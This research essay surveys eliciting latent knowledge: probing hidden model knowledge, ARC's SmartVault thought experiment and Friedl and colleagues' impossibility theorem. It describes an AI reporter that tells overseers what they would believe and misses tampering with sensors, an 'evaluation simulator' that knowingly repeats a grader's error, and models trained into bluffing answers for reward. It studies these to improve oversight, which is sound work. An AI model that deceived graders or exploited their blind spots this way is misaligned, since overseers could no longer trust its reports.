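Implicit knowledge is latent knowledge that shapes a model's outputs but that the model cannot state or support with a source. A model would have implicit knowledge if, for example, it gave good advice by weighing diet, sleep and temperament in a way nobody has a name for. Arguments about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) often confuse implicit knowledge with knowledge that is much easier to elicit, so it helps to give four cases separate names.

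Withheld knowledge is what a model could state but is trained or told not to, as with the secret-keeping models. In a recall failure, the model has the fact in some form but writes something else, even though it wasn't trained or told to withhold it. A model may also state a conclusion that rests on many weak cues, with no source to cite, and may not be able to identify which cues led to it. A model may also hold knowledge in concepts that people lack, so that no existing human sentence expresses it.

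Implicit knowledge includes conclusions a model draws from weak cues and concepts that people lack. Recall failures are a borderline case, since a better prompt may get the model to state the fact. A method that works on one case can be useless on another. For example, getting past a refusal does not help a model that cannot find the word, and asking for a quotation does not help when no quotation supports the conclusion.

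### Information that nobody can check

Christiano described the harder cases in 2020, a year before the ELK report. In his example, a model predicts very well what a person called Alice will say next by representing what she is thinking. Researchers can train and test these predictions by waiting to hear what she says, but they cannot test an answer to "What is Alice thinking?" this way, and the model may be unable to give one. They can only ask the model what she would say in different situations and draw their own conclusions about her thoughts.

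Christiano called information accessible if people can reach it by checking or by transfer. Checking means confirming a claim, even just once during training, using other information that is already accessible. Transfer is possible because the simplest model that gives checkable answers may also give answers that people cannot check. For example, a model that learns to predict the next minute, hour and day might also predict next year if it works by simulating the physics accurately. Christiano thought this kind of transfer was risky to rely on, even for long-range predictions. Information is inaccessible if people cannot reach it by any combination of checking and transfer.

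He doubted that transfer would reach Alice's thoughts. A model that predicts her words may already have almost everything it needs to represent her thoughts, but describing them takes extra machinery that training only on predictions does not require. The same gap separates what is on a computer's screen from whether someone has compromised the computer. Researchers who try to train the model to give the missing description encounter an early version of the human simulator.

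Whether knowledge is accessible depends on what people can check or train for, not on what the model can state. The experimenters chose the secret word, so it is accessible to them even if the model denies knowing it. Alice's thoughts could remain inaccessible even if the model described them fluently, because nobody could check whether the description was true.

Christiano worried more about intuitions than about scientific theories. A theory may be justified only by its record of good predictions, but it is usually very simple. A programmer's sense that some code will be hard to maintain may also be justified only by its record, but it comes from a large group of intuitions built up over years. Machine learning likewise selects the model that fits the data best, so he expected it to produce hypotheses that people do not understand.

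### Answers a model ranks first but never gives

Models also fail to state ordinary facts that nobody has trained them to conceal. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) compared what a model's internal activity reveals about an answer with what its outputs reveal. The researchers put about 1,700 questions to three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on facts such as the maker of a vehicle or the author of a book. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and another model marked them right or wrong. If the sample did not include the dataset's own answer, the researchers added it.

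They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Let *S(q, a)* be a score for answer *a* to question *q*. Then

*K* = (pairs in which the right answer has the higher *S*) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer).

A model with *K* = 1 ranks every right answer above every wrong one. For external knowledge, *S* comes from the model's output probabilities. The researchers tried the probability of writing the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct.

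For internal knowledge, *S* comes from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity after the model has processed a question and a candidate answer. The probe estimates how likely the answer is to be right. The researchers trained it on labelled examples, mostly from questions the model already answered correctly, so that the model's activity would contain something to learn from. They also kept the people, companies and works in the training questions out of the test questions. Otherwise the probe might have learned facts from its training examples, and its score would not have measured the model's knowledge.

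The probe ranked answers better than any external score for every model and question type. *K* was higher with the probe by a relative gap of 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B. In a smaller test on the larger Qwen3-32B, the gap was 12.5%.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also a BMW engine, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. It never wrote the dataset's answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts. When the researchers asked it whether each answer was true, it gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, 0.98. The probe ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones.

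For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure fell to 7.2% when the model also had to give the dataset's answer a probability below 1%.

The probe would be of limited use to an overseer because it can only rank answers that someone gives it. When the researchers used the probe to choose among the model's own samples, average accuracy rose from 21.2% for the model's default answer to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when they added the right answer to the list, but an overseer who does not know the answer cannot add it and so gets only the smaller gain.

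Such a probe may be detecting something other than truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that a model's internal activity mainly reflects whether it is recalling stored knowledge, and much less whether its answer is true. It found that a false answer based on a strong association can arise through nearly the same internal process as a true one. BMW's link with "B58" looks like such an association. Gekhman and colleagues' design offers some protection, because the probe has to rank competing answers to one question, which is harder than noticing that the model is unsure.

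Later work suggests that many of these facts are less deeply hidden than the probe results imply. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the part of the article that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could answer four questions about it, two of which asked for the relation in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may get a model to state knowledge that seems readable only from its internals.

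A very small hint is sometimes enough for a model to state what it knows. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and had them complete it. On answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors. The first token can reveal much of the answer, so they also compared correct first tokens with wrong ones of the same type that the model had rated equally likely. The models continued the correct ones more confidently, which suggests that they recognized them. Without the hint, the models rarely produced the correct first token because they ranked a wrong one higher.

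*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) shows that reinforcement learning can also turn a model's rare correct answers into reliable recall. Training can only reinforce an answer that the model sometimes produces, so this method may not recover the answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples. It also needs a way to recognize correct answers, so it works on information that people can check.

Similar gaps appear when the question calls for a judgement. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 94% of the time about which capabilities a query requires, while the model itself, given four examples, was right 68% of the time. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compares the grammatical knowledge in a model's word probabilities with its answers to direct questions about grammar, and calls the difference the "inarticulate gap". For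 the languages with the most data, this gap shrank from 0.473 in the smallest Gemma 3 model tested to 0.070 in the largest, so part of what looks like knowledge a model cannot state may be a small model's trouble with the question's format.

### Conclusions that rest on many weak cues

Some of the clearest evidence about weak cues comes from human debaters. Elizabeth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI with Christiano, tried debates about short stories in which the judge saw only limited quotations. Afterward, she doubted that debate would work reliably on questions of implied meaning, such as whether a story has a particular subtext. The debaters did not really know why they read the text as they did. They started with expectations about its meaning and revised them in response to style and word choice, often without being able to tell which details had persuaded them.

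Barnes also saw a problem with evidence that is spread thinly over many quotations. If the cues are independent, their effects multiply:

final odds = starting odds × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ,

where each *r* is how many times likelier that cue would be if the reading were right than if it were wrong. Suppose a judge starts at even odds and sees ten cues with *r* = 1.5. Any one of them would raise the judge's probability from 50% to 60%. Together they raise it to about 98%. But if all ten repeat the same hint, the judge should stop at 60%. An honest debater therefore needs to know roughly how much each quotation is worth and has to convince the judge that the quotations add to one another. Debaters who cannot tell what persuaded them are in no position to do this.

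Implicit knowledge can arise inside a hidden-text experiment. Every word that shaped the debater's reading is in the story, but the debater may still have no passage that would convince the judge. This could explain some of the debates that Khan and colleagues' judges got wrong, where quotations could not easily demonstrate the right answer. To study the problem deliberately, researchers would need questions on which careful readers agree but cannot say why. The readers' agreement would serve as the answer key.

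*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, reports that the team moved from stories to physics puzzles in 2019, partly because the puzzles use concepts that are unfamiliar to the judge. The team wanted questions that debaters could answer by understanding the problem, without relying on observation alone. A question about slinkies, the coiled spring toys, did not qualify, because videos show what a slinky does but nobody on the team could find a compelling explanation of why. The researchers neither expected nor required debate to work in such a case. Choosing questions this way was sensible for studying arguments, but it excluded the predictions that worried Christiano, which are supported only by a track record.

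In 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave 125 words of an unpublished column to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which named her as the most likely author. It also identified her from a school progress report and from about 500 words of a fantasy novel. She writes in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument, that its explanations were often "absolute nonsense". One explanation was that people in the effective altruism movement famously love a film she had reviewed. Piper thinks the model picks up habits of style that it cannot describe and makes up its reasons afterwards.

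She could confirm the name because she had written the text. Anyone else would have had to judge the answer by how often the model is right about other texts. It is also unclear how much the model relies on style. *Claude knows who you are* (2026), a forum post on the same ability, drew several successful replications, but one reader got four successes and four failures and thought the successes depended more on topic than on style.

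*Claude doesn't know who you are* (2026) reports that the next version, Opus 4.8, refused the task much more often and never named the post's author when it did guess. Some readers suspected that Anthropic had trained it to hide the ability, and one noticed that its reasoning came oddly close to the right person before it gave up. Others thought that the model had lost the ability or had become worse in general. From the outside, withheld knowledge, a recall failure and ignorance can look the same. An elaborate prompt might get past the refusal, but one reader pointed out that it might also bias the guess. A person who did not already know the author would have no way to notice the bias.

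### Patterns a model can put into words

Models can sometimes state what they have pieced together from scattered evidence. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on the distances between well-known cities and five places with labels such as "City 50337", which stood for Paris. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the labelled place, and the researchers added noise to the distances. No training example identified any of the five places. When the researchers asked which city a label stood for, the trained models gave the right name 56% of the time on average.

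Another of their tasks is a fairly pure case of learning from many weak cues. They trained models on the results of single coin flips and asked how biased the coin was. A model has to combine at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. The models' direct answers were not very accurate. But those trained on the 80% coin gave "0.8" a consistently higher probability, which let the researchers identify the coin that 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models had learned.

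The models could also write a definition of a simple function, such as *x* + 14, after seeing only its inputs and outputs. They had more trouble with complicated functions. When the training data mixed two functions without naming either, they did poorly, though still better than the baseline. Training on the examples worked better than putting up to 200 of them in the prompt, and prompting essentially failed on the city and coin tasks. Treutlein and colleagues infer that the models probably work out the answer during training rather than reconstructing it from remembered examples when asked.

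A model can therefore state a conclusion without being able to support it. The model that answers "Paris" has no document to cite, because none gives that answer. In these tests, it helped that each pattern already had a short human description, whether a city's name, a number or a line of code.

Later experiments ask models to describe their own habits. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts work by Betley and colleagues, who trained models to make risky choices and found that the models could then describe themselves as risk-seeking. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025) tested a tendency that is harder to name, by training GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different attributes. The models could then report those weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices. Further training made the reports more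 accurate, and the improvement carried over to other complex decisions.

The model can list the attributes in a combination it has learned and give the weight of each, which is good evidence that a learned combination can be described even if it has no name. But people had already named the individual attributes, and the experimenters had set the weights, so they could check the reports.

The ability is also unreliable. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, found that a very small change to a model can induce it, but that models represent it separately for different tasks, so a model that describes one of its habits well may not describe another well. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) likewise treats self-reports as unreliable without training, and presents an add-on trained to make models report what they have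 learned.

### Concepts that people lack

All of these experiments test concepts that people already have, so the researchers could write down the right answer before they started, even if the model struggled to produce it. They might not be able to do that with an ontology mismatch. If the SmartVault's predictor relies on its unfamiliar transistor pattern, asking for more reasoning or supplying the first token will not help, because there is no existing phrase for that pattern to complete. Chess concepts that researchers have extracted from AlphaZero, a game-playing system, may be a real example of such a mismatch.

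ARC's target makes this a little easier because the owners do not need to learn the concept. Something still has to connect the transistor pattern to the word "stolen". A model might already have that connection, in which case a plain question could work. It might also never have needed one, as with the model that predicts Alice's words without describing her thoughts.

| Case | Example | What the model can state | How people can check it |
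|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld knowledge | User's gender (Cywiński and colleagues) | The fact, once a method gets past the denial | Experimenters chose the fact |
| Recall failure | Right answers missing from 1,000 samples (Gekhman and colleagues) | Often a wrong answer, sometimes the right one after a hint or reasoning | Dataset's answers |
| Many weak cues | A story's subtext (Barnes); an author's identity (The Argument) | The conclusion, without a reliable account of what supports it | Agreement among careful readers; the author's own word |
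| Concepts people lack | A break-in represented as an unfamiliar transistor pattern (the SmartVault) | Possibly nothing that people would understand | No known check if the sensors are fooled |

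## The argument that private facts miss the hard part

Researchers must state a secret in their own words before they can plant it in a model. Some argue that private-fact experiments therefore miss the hard part of ELK. Christiano and colleagues had worked through most of this argument by 2021, because one of the first remedies they considered for the SmartVault closely resembles a private-fact experiment.

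In this remedy, a trusted person operates the vault's actuators, tries to fool other people who watch the footage, and then labels each scene. The operator knows when the diamond is gone because they arranged it, so the reporter gets training examples that look safe but carry the label "stolen". A human simulator that copies the observers mislabels these examples, but the direct translator labels them correctly as long as the predictor detected the tampering.

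Suppose people could think of a hundred ways to hack the camera. The operator thinks of methods 7, 9 and 42 and uses method 9. An observer thinks of methods 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of any of them and concludes that the camera has not been hacked. The two know the same amount about software, but carrying out one method is easier than guessing which of a hundred someone else used.

Christiano and colleagues reply that a reporter could check all hundred. They treat a person's understanding of the world as a Bayes net, a network of variables in which the probability of each depends on the variables that point to it. Given the actions *a* and the footage *v*, the network assigns a probability to the answer to any question *q* that people have concepts for:

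*P*ₕ(*q* | *a*, *v*).

Real observers estimate this probability poorly because they consider only a few explanations. A simple human simulator copies their estimate. A thorough human simulator calculates the probability as well as it can, so it accounts for all 100 hacks, including number 9, and outputs "stolen". Its answer matches the operator's label, even though it takes only the footage from the predictor.

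Perfect inference of this kind isn't feasible. If the operator encrypted a message, an equally knowledgeable observer might need exponential time to recover it. But the thorough simulator only has to match the predictor. If the predictor forecast the footage correctly, it must have found the vulnerability, so the simulator can probably find it too. If the predictor missed it, the direct translator will be wrong too. Christiano and colleagues admit this reasoning has some subtleties, but if it holds, the operator's labels give the direct translator no advantage.

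The two reporters differ when an attack depends on something that no operator understands, such as the unnoticed pattern in transistor behaviour. An operator who set it off would do so by accident and be as surprised as the observers, so the thorough simulator would report that the diamond is safe.

### Teaching the operator more

The obvious response is to teach the operator about transistors. AI assistants could run experiments, find arguments and explain the results, with debate or a similar method to keep them honest. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that all of this works, so their objection would stand even if judges got every hidden-story debate right.

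A better-informed operator can stage attacks that defeat a simulator limited to the old human concepts. The problem is the effort needed to become better informed. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, keeps any small adjustment that improves the predictions, while science changes people's picture of the world in steps they can follow. The two may need different amounts of effort to reach the same knowledge. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might be much easier to train than a model that can explain why a given protein folds as it does.

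Christiano and colleagues want a solution that adds little to the computation needed to train the predictor, because developers would otherwise be tempted to do without it. Within that limit, the assistants may run out of computation while the predictor still knows things that nobody has explained. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the rules for a contest on the problem, says that people could eventually understand these things with enough time or AI help. It is also only plausible that explaining everything would take too much computation. This counterexample would fail if someone showed that groups of people doing science can learn whatever gradient descent can learn about as efficiently.

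Another strategy, imitative generalization, lets people adopt what training finds. A computer searches for the change to people's Bayes net that would let them make the best predictions. This might close the gap in efficiency, but the best network may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". It might also keep the old names but change what they refer to, which would be worse if nobody noticed. People could then predict footage very well but would have no way to ask where the diamond is.

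This is the ontology mismatch at the end of ARC's sequence of counterexamples. Ontology identification means working out which parts of the model's picture of the world correspond to which human concepts. The standard example is a model that represents the world as atoms while people think in terms of solid objects, but Christiano and colleagues consider this mismatch unlikely and probably one of the easier ones to translate. They worry more about messy mismatches, where people would not recognize the model's internal structures as concepts.

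They don't think the mismatch makes the problem hopeless. Suppose aliens who were simulating our universe gave us the code. Discovering the universe's rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but with the code running in front of us, we might find the parts that correspond to people and tables in a few years. The right match might be obvious once we had it. There is still no account of how people would recognize the right match for any model they were given.

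### An invented example with 100 scenes

In an invented example, 80 of 100 scenes are clear to any observer, 15 hide tampering that the operator could explain, and 5 hide tampering that relies on physics no human knows. In all 20 scenes with hidden tampering, the diamond is gone but the footage looks normal, so anyone who misses the tampering answers "safe". The simple human simulator is right about 80 scenes, the thorough one about 95, and the direct translator about all 100.

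The researchers see only how well each reporter matches the training labels:

| Training labels | Simple human simulator | Thorough human simulator | Direct translator | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer labels the 80 clear scenes | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | All three tie |
| Operator labels those 80 and the 15 explainable ones | 80 of 95 | 95 of 95 | 95 of 95 | Thorough simulator and translator tie |
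| Operator labels all 100 and is wrong about 5 | 85 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 95 of 100 | Thorough simulator |
| Correct labels for all 100 | 80 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 100 of 100 | Translator |

The operator's private knowledge rules out the simple simulator, which is an improvement over the observer's labels, but it cannot distinguish between the other two. If the operator also labels scenes that nobody understands, the mistaken labels favour the thorough simulator.

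Now suppose AI assistants explain the physics behind 3 of the last 5 scenes. The operator can then label 98 scenes correctly, and a simulator that uses the improved human concepts gets the same 98 right. The simulator again matches the direct translator on every scene the operator can label correctly, and the two would differ only on the remaining two scenes.

Researchers might choose between the direct translator and the simulator by looking at how a reporter works as well as what it answers. Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing complexity, since a simulator must contain a whole model of human understanding while a translator only has to map the predictor's concepts to human ones. But that mapping grows with the predictor, and for a large enough predictor it could be more complex than the simulator. They had more hope for penalizing computing time, because the translator can reuse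 work that the predictor has already done. They could not rule out that a clever set of questions would make simulation slow enough for this penalty to favor the translator.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited other ideas in early 2022. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes. One family of proposals starts from two worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where it has been stolen. A human simulator gives the same answer in both worlds and a direct translator does not, so training could reward reporters whose answers vary for the same footage. However, a bad reporter could earn this reward without translating anything, by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the footage.

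### The argument in four steps

The case against private-fact experiments as tests of ELK can be set out as follows:

1. The hard part of ELK is getting truthful reports where no human could supply the answer.
2. People choose private facts and state them in human terms.
3. A reporter confined to human concepts can therefore pass a test made of private facts.
4. So a pass does not reveal a direct translator.

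This is a good argument about the operator's labels, but it is weaker for private facts in general, and each step needs some revision.

### How much of the problem lies beyond human concepts

Christiano and colleagues are much less certain than the first premise requires. They tentatively divide ELK into ontology identification and learned optimization, in which the trained model runs its own search or learning process. They did not know whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. A low figure would not by itself show that the experiments test the hard part, because planting a secret word does not test learned optimization either. ELK can also be difficult without any ontology mismatch. Friedl and colleagues proved an impossibility theorem that assumes the model and its developers share all the same variables.

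The phrase "no human could supply the answer" can also mislead, because it might mean either that nobody could understand the answer or that nobody could work it out from the evidence. ARC's narrow version of ELK covers only straightforward questions, so it requires only the second. "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" is as easy to understand in the last 5 scenes as in the first 80, and the reporter can answer "no" without mentioning transistors.

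Christiano and colleagues give an odder example, in which someone has replaced part of Bob's brain with a tiny machine. When Alice asks for the capital of France, the machine makes Bob say "Paris". An honest reporter doesn't have to describe the machine, but it must not say that Bob answered because he learned the capital at school.

Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes using scenes without tampering to find the normal explanation for why the diamond appears safe, and then testing whether that explanation still applies to a new scene. This method would detect that something other than the usual cause was at work, without having to translate the unfamiliar transistor pattern into words. The paper outlines a research programme, so it shows only that the missing vocabulary might be avoidable.

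In *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a post about its tampering experiments, Redwood Research's team guesses that detecting tampering is both the most important and the most tractable class of ELK problems. A reviewer replied that the team overstates the importance of this class, because for most important tasks nobody can build measurements robust and redundant enough for the approach to work. If the reviewer is right, success at detecting tampering would leave much of ELK unsolved.

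### Answer keys that the method never sees

Every scored experiment needs an answer key in terms that people understand. If having such a key disqualified a test, no experiment could confirm even a correct solution to ELK. A test's validity depends instead on whether the method being tested can use the key.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* includes a dataset in which measurements can indicate that a diamond is present when it is gone. The vault is a short Python program with a list that holds the diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" run code that may alter the list, and three measurements then check the contents' shininess, their hardness and whether their printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the protector alters the code behind the shininess and description measurements, and the robber then swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock, so all three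 measurements still indicate that the diamond is there.

The detector trains on 5,000 trusted programs, built from simple actions that never falsify the measurements, and 20,000 untrusted ones. A tenth of the untrusted programs are complete fakes like this one, but no label identifies them. The researchers use the true labels to score the finished detector and to train a separate model that shows how well a detector could do. They also use the true labels to decide which techniques to feature in the main part of the paper. This leaks a little information that an overseer without true labels would not have when choosing a technique.

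Withholding the key prevents the experimenters' knowledge from reaching the method through training, but humans can still understand the tampering. People wrote the 76 templates for the harder actions, and a patient programmer or a thorough human simulator could follow what each program does.

A better test would use the difference between knowing what happened and knowing how it happened. Someone who opens the vault can see that the diamond is gone without having heard of the transistor pattern. Researchers can likewise measure a protein's shape without knowing how it folded. Labels like these are in plain human terms, yet they could cover some of the last 5 scenes. So the second premise is true of secret words and hidden stories, where the experimenters know exactly what they planted, but not of every experiment with an answer key.

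Such labels are available only while someone can inspect the outcome safely. In the worst case that Christiano and colleagues consider, the system incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspection report itself. Experiments on small models avoid this danger, which is a good reason to run them early.

### Which bad reporters a private fact rules out

A thorough human simulator could pass the operator's test because the tampering left clues in the actions or the footage. Some private facts leave no clues. For example, two hidden stories can have the same question and the same two options but opposite right answers. The overseer sees the same material in both cases, so a reporter that uses only that material must give the same answer twice and will be right exactly once. Over many such pairs it scores 50%, however thorough it is.

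A good score on such a test would show that the reporter uses information that the model has and the overseer cannot see. This rules out the simple human simulator, and also the thorough one if the overseer's evidence contains no clues. So if "confined to human concepts" means confined to the human's evidence, the third premise is false as stated.

A different reporter can still pass by translating the model's knowledge wherever it matches a human concept and reporting what a person would believe everywhere else. The Alignment Research Center considered a related proposal, which trains a model to compress the predictor's internal state, and thought the best compressor would probably translate directly in some places and imitate people in others. A mixed reporter like this would reveal the secret word, answer questions about the story and catch all 15 of the operator's tricks, but it would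 still call the diamond safe in the last 5 scenes.

Most of the private-fact experiments were not designed to separate these reporters. Nobody in the hidden-story debates trained a reporter on easy questions and then tested it on questions the judge could not answer. The secret-keeping models learned to deny a fact, and the auditors tried to get around the denial. Karvonen and colleagues' Activation Oracles came closest, but they usually missed the secret word, so even the test with familiar concepts was far from solved.

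### How much a pass is worth

With these repairs, the conclusion holds. Suppose researchers think the simple simulator, the mixed reporter and the direct translator are equally likely, and the reporter then gets all 15 of the operator's scenes right. This eliminates the simple simulator and raises the probability of the direct translator from one third to one half. Another thousand scenes of the same kind would leave that probability unchanged, because the mixed reporter and the direct translator give the same answers to all of them.

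A reporter's failure can be more informative than its success. A direct translator would report any planted fact that the model was using, so a reporter that misses such a fact is not a direct translator, at least for that fact. Experimenters need to check that the model was using the fact at the time, because a secret-keeping model may refuse a question without using the fact.

The remaining uncertainty matters more if the last kind of scene is common. In the example, 5 scenes in 100 are of this kind, but nobody knows the figure for a real system. If advanced models think mostly in human concepts, such scenes should be rare, and the mixed reporter is nearly as good as the direct translator. But if a search for effective plans tends to favour plans that people cannot follow, such scenes will turn up where they do the most damage.

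The tie may also be avoidable. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers a case where a linear translation connects the model's features to human ones, which means that each human feature is a weighted sum of the model's. If the scenes that people understand are varied enough, only one set of weights fits them all, and the ambiguity vanishes. For a simple illustration, let

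*answer* = *w*₁*u* + *w*₂*t*,

where *u* tracks whether someone has lifted the diamond and *t* tracks the transistor pattern. If *t* is zero in every labelled scene, training cannot determine *w*₂. If *t* varies independently of *u* in some of those scenes, training can find *w*₂, even though nobody knows what *t* represents.

This result is encouraging for experiments with varied labels, because people only have to be right about the outcome of each scene. But it assumes that a linear translation exists and that the reporter is limited to linear translations, while ARC's counterexamples allow translations of any complexity. In a discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification*, one participant noted that people learn one another's concepts from a few examples and can tell when someone has understood. The participant thought this process was not very "black box", so it may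 not help much when the only evidence is a reporter's answers. ARC likewise suspected that better data would not be enough and that training would probably have to account for the model's internal structure.

The argument therefore limits what a pass can show, but the experiments are still useful. Christiano and colleagues would use similar tests if they had to supervise a powerful system at short notice. They would train many different reporters, include deliberately tricky scenes, use debate and related methods to improve the labels, and treat a plan as suspect if any reporter described tampering. Given more time, they would also train reporters on labels from less capable overseers and test them against more capable overseers held out from training. In the 100-scene example, this means training on the 80 clear scenes and testing on the 15 that only the operator can explain.

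## Whether honesty learned on checkable answers extends to uncheckable ones

Training a reporter on the 80 clear scenes and scoring it on the 15 harder ones would be worthwhile even if the predictor thought entirely in human concepts. Correct answers in training do not determine how a model will answer outside its training, even when no unfamiliar transistor patterns are involved. The best argument for private-fact experiments is that if part of the hard problem arises with ordinary facts, researchers can study that part using facts they can choose, hide and score.

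### The weather reporter

Friedl and colleagues make this difficulty precise with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of cause and effect that include a decision-making agent. Circles stand for chance variables such as rainfall, squares for the agent's decisions, and diamonds for the score the agent is trained to maximize. An arrow from a variable into a decision means the agent knows that variable's value when it decides.

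The main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather. It receives a report with the temperature, rainfall and wind speed. In the diagram, all three have arrows into the AI's answer, which makes them observable. Sunshine is latent. It influences the measurements, so the AI may be able to infer it, but no instrument records it. The developers can't observe sunshine either, so they can't reward correct answers about it, and the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the training score.

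An honest answer, in their definition, is the agent's best guess. Write Pr_A for probabilities in the agent's own model of the world and *o* for what it observes. The answer *y* to a question about *Y* is honest if

Pr_A(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr_A(*Y* = *y′* | *o*) for every possible value *y′*.

An agent that thinks sunshine is 60% likely and answers "sunny" is honest even if the day was cloudy. In that case its answer is not truthful, because truthfulness requires the answer to be right.

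When a sufficiently capable agent has observed enough to settle a question, its honest answer is also the true one. This helps developers, who can't see an agent's beliefs but can reward true answers to questions they can check.

In a variation on the weather example, suppose the developers grade answers about wind by reading the same report as the agent. Their feedback is always correct while the instruments work, so an honest agent and an agent that has learned to give whatever answer the developers would mark as right both get perfect scores in training. After training, the wind gauge jams at zero, and the agent has learned of the fault but the developers have not. The honest agent ignores the gauge and estimates the wind from the other readings, while the other agent says "no wind". Their answers differ even though everyone involved knows what wind is.

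### The theorem and its proof

Friedl and colleagues call the second agent an evaluation simulator, which is a human simulator whose grader need not be a person. Their impossibility theorem assumes that the evaluator is right throughout training but wrong in at least one situation outside it. It also assumes that the training strategy is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training, so as far as the developers know, it could produce any of them. Under these assumptions, training may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

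The proof compares two ways of scoring an answer *D*. Slightly simplified, they are

*U*(truth) = 1 if *D* = *Y*, and 0 otherwise;

*U*(evaluator) = 1 if *D* = *E*, and 0 otherwise,

where *Y* is the true value and *E* is the evaluator's verdict. In training *E* always equals *Y*, so the same answers maximize both scores. Now take an agent that maximizes *U*(evaluator) in every situation, including those outside training. It is perfect in training, so an indifferent strategy may return it. When the evaluator makes a mistake, this agent knows the true value and gives the evaluator's answer.

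The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption of indifference. Real training procedures tend to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, often simpler ones. If reporting a belief is simpler than modelling a grader, training may usually produce honest agents, and the theorem doesn't rule this out. Experiments could show how often it does.

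Developers also can't solve the problem by finding a better way to reward honesty. In some auctions, bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them, but only because the winner actually gets the object. Friedl and colleagues point out that a model has to keep answering honestly after training, when its answers are no longer rewarded.

The theorem assumes shared variables and questions that clearly refer to them, so the difficulty it describes remains even when there is nothing to translate. This helps the defence of private facts.

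The theorem also leaves room for methods that look inside the model. Two agents that behave identically in training may work differently inside, and a strategy that detects the difference no longer treats them the same. Friedl and colleagues leave feedback based on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to future work. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) studies a scheme in which a lie detector flags suspicious responses while the training data is being labelled, so the feedback does not depend on the answers alone. The detector then has to be reliable on answers that nobody can check, which raises the same problem for the detector.

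### Rewarding a verdict nobody can check

Friedl and colleagues prove a more pessimistic result for feedback that contains mistakes. If the agent can learn during training to predict the evaluator's mistakes, every optimal agent is an evaluation simulator. The vault operator's five wrong labels would make every optimal agent an evaluation simulator in this way.

How bad this is in practice depends on the payoffs. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, asked models whether Python functions were correct. A model that answers "buggy" has to supply an input on which the function fails, and a program checks it. Tests can't prove that a function is correct, so the reward pays for "correct" without any check. On a buggy function, "correct" is therefore a bluff that always earns *b*. An honest answer earns *r*, but only if the input works, which happens with probability *p*. Honesty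 pays better on average when

*p r* > *b*.

One of their models had *p* = 0.735 before this training, so bluffing has the higher expected payoff when *r* and *b* are equal, and honesty needs *r* to be at least 1.36 times *b*. The researchers tried seven combinations of model and task, including logic puzzles and school mathematics. No run with *pr/b* above 1 ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time. Below 1, most runs collapsed into bluffing, although some recovered because training improved the model's evidence quickly enough. Raising *r* much further, to *pr/b* = 3, led both code models to call about half of the correct programs buggy.

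So a grader with predictable blind spots need not produce a dishonest model if honest answers come with evidence and that evidence earns a high reward. An input that breaks a program is evidence of this kind, as is a quotation in a debate. A claim about a story's subtext, or about a diamond behind a compromised camera, has no such evidence to reward. Bottman and Oblomkov also scored honesty on new problems of the same kind as the training problems, so their results don't show whether honesty carries over to a different kind of question. On one of the logic tasks, a probe fitted before this training could still read the right answer from the model's internal activity after the model had collapsed into bluffing.

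### English speakers supervising a model that knows French

In 2021, Christiano's *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* proposed a direct test of whether honesty carries over to answers that overseers can't check. The test uses a language model trained on English and French text. Overseers who speak only English ask it about French sentences. They can use a textbook to check its answers about grammar and a dictionary to check its answers about the meanings of words. They have no good way to check its answers about tone, such as whether the speaker sounds angry or sad.

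| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
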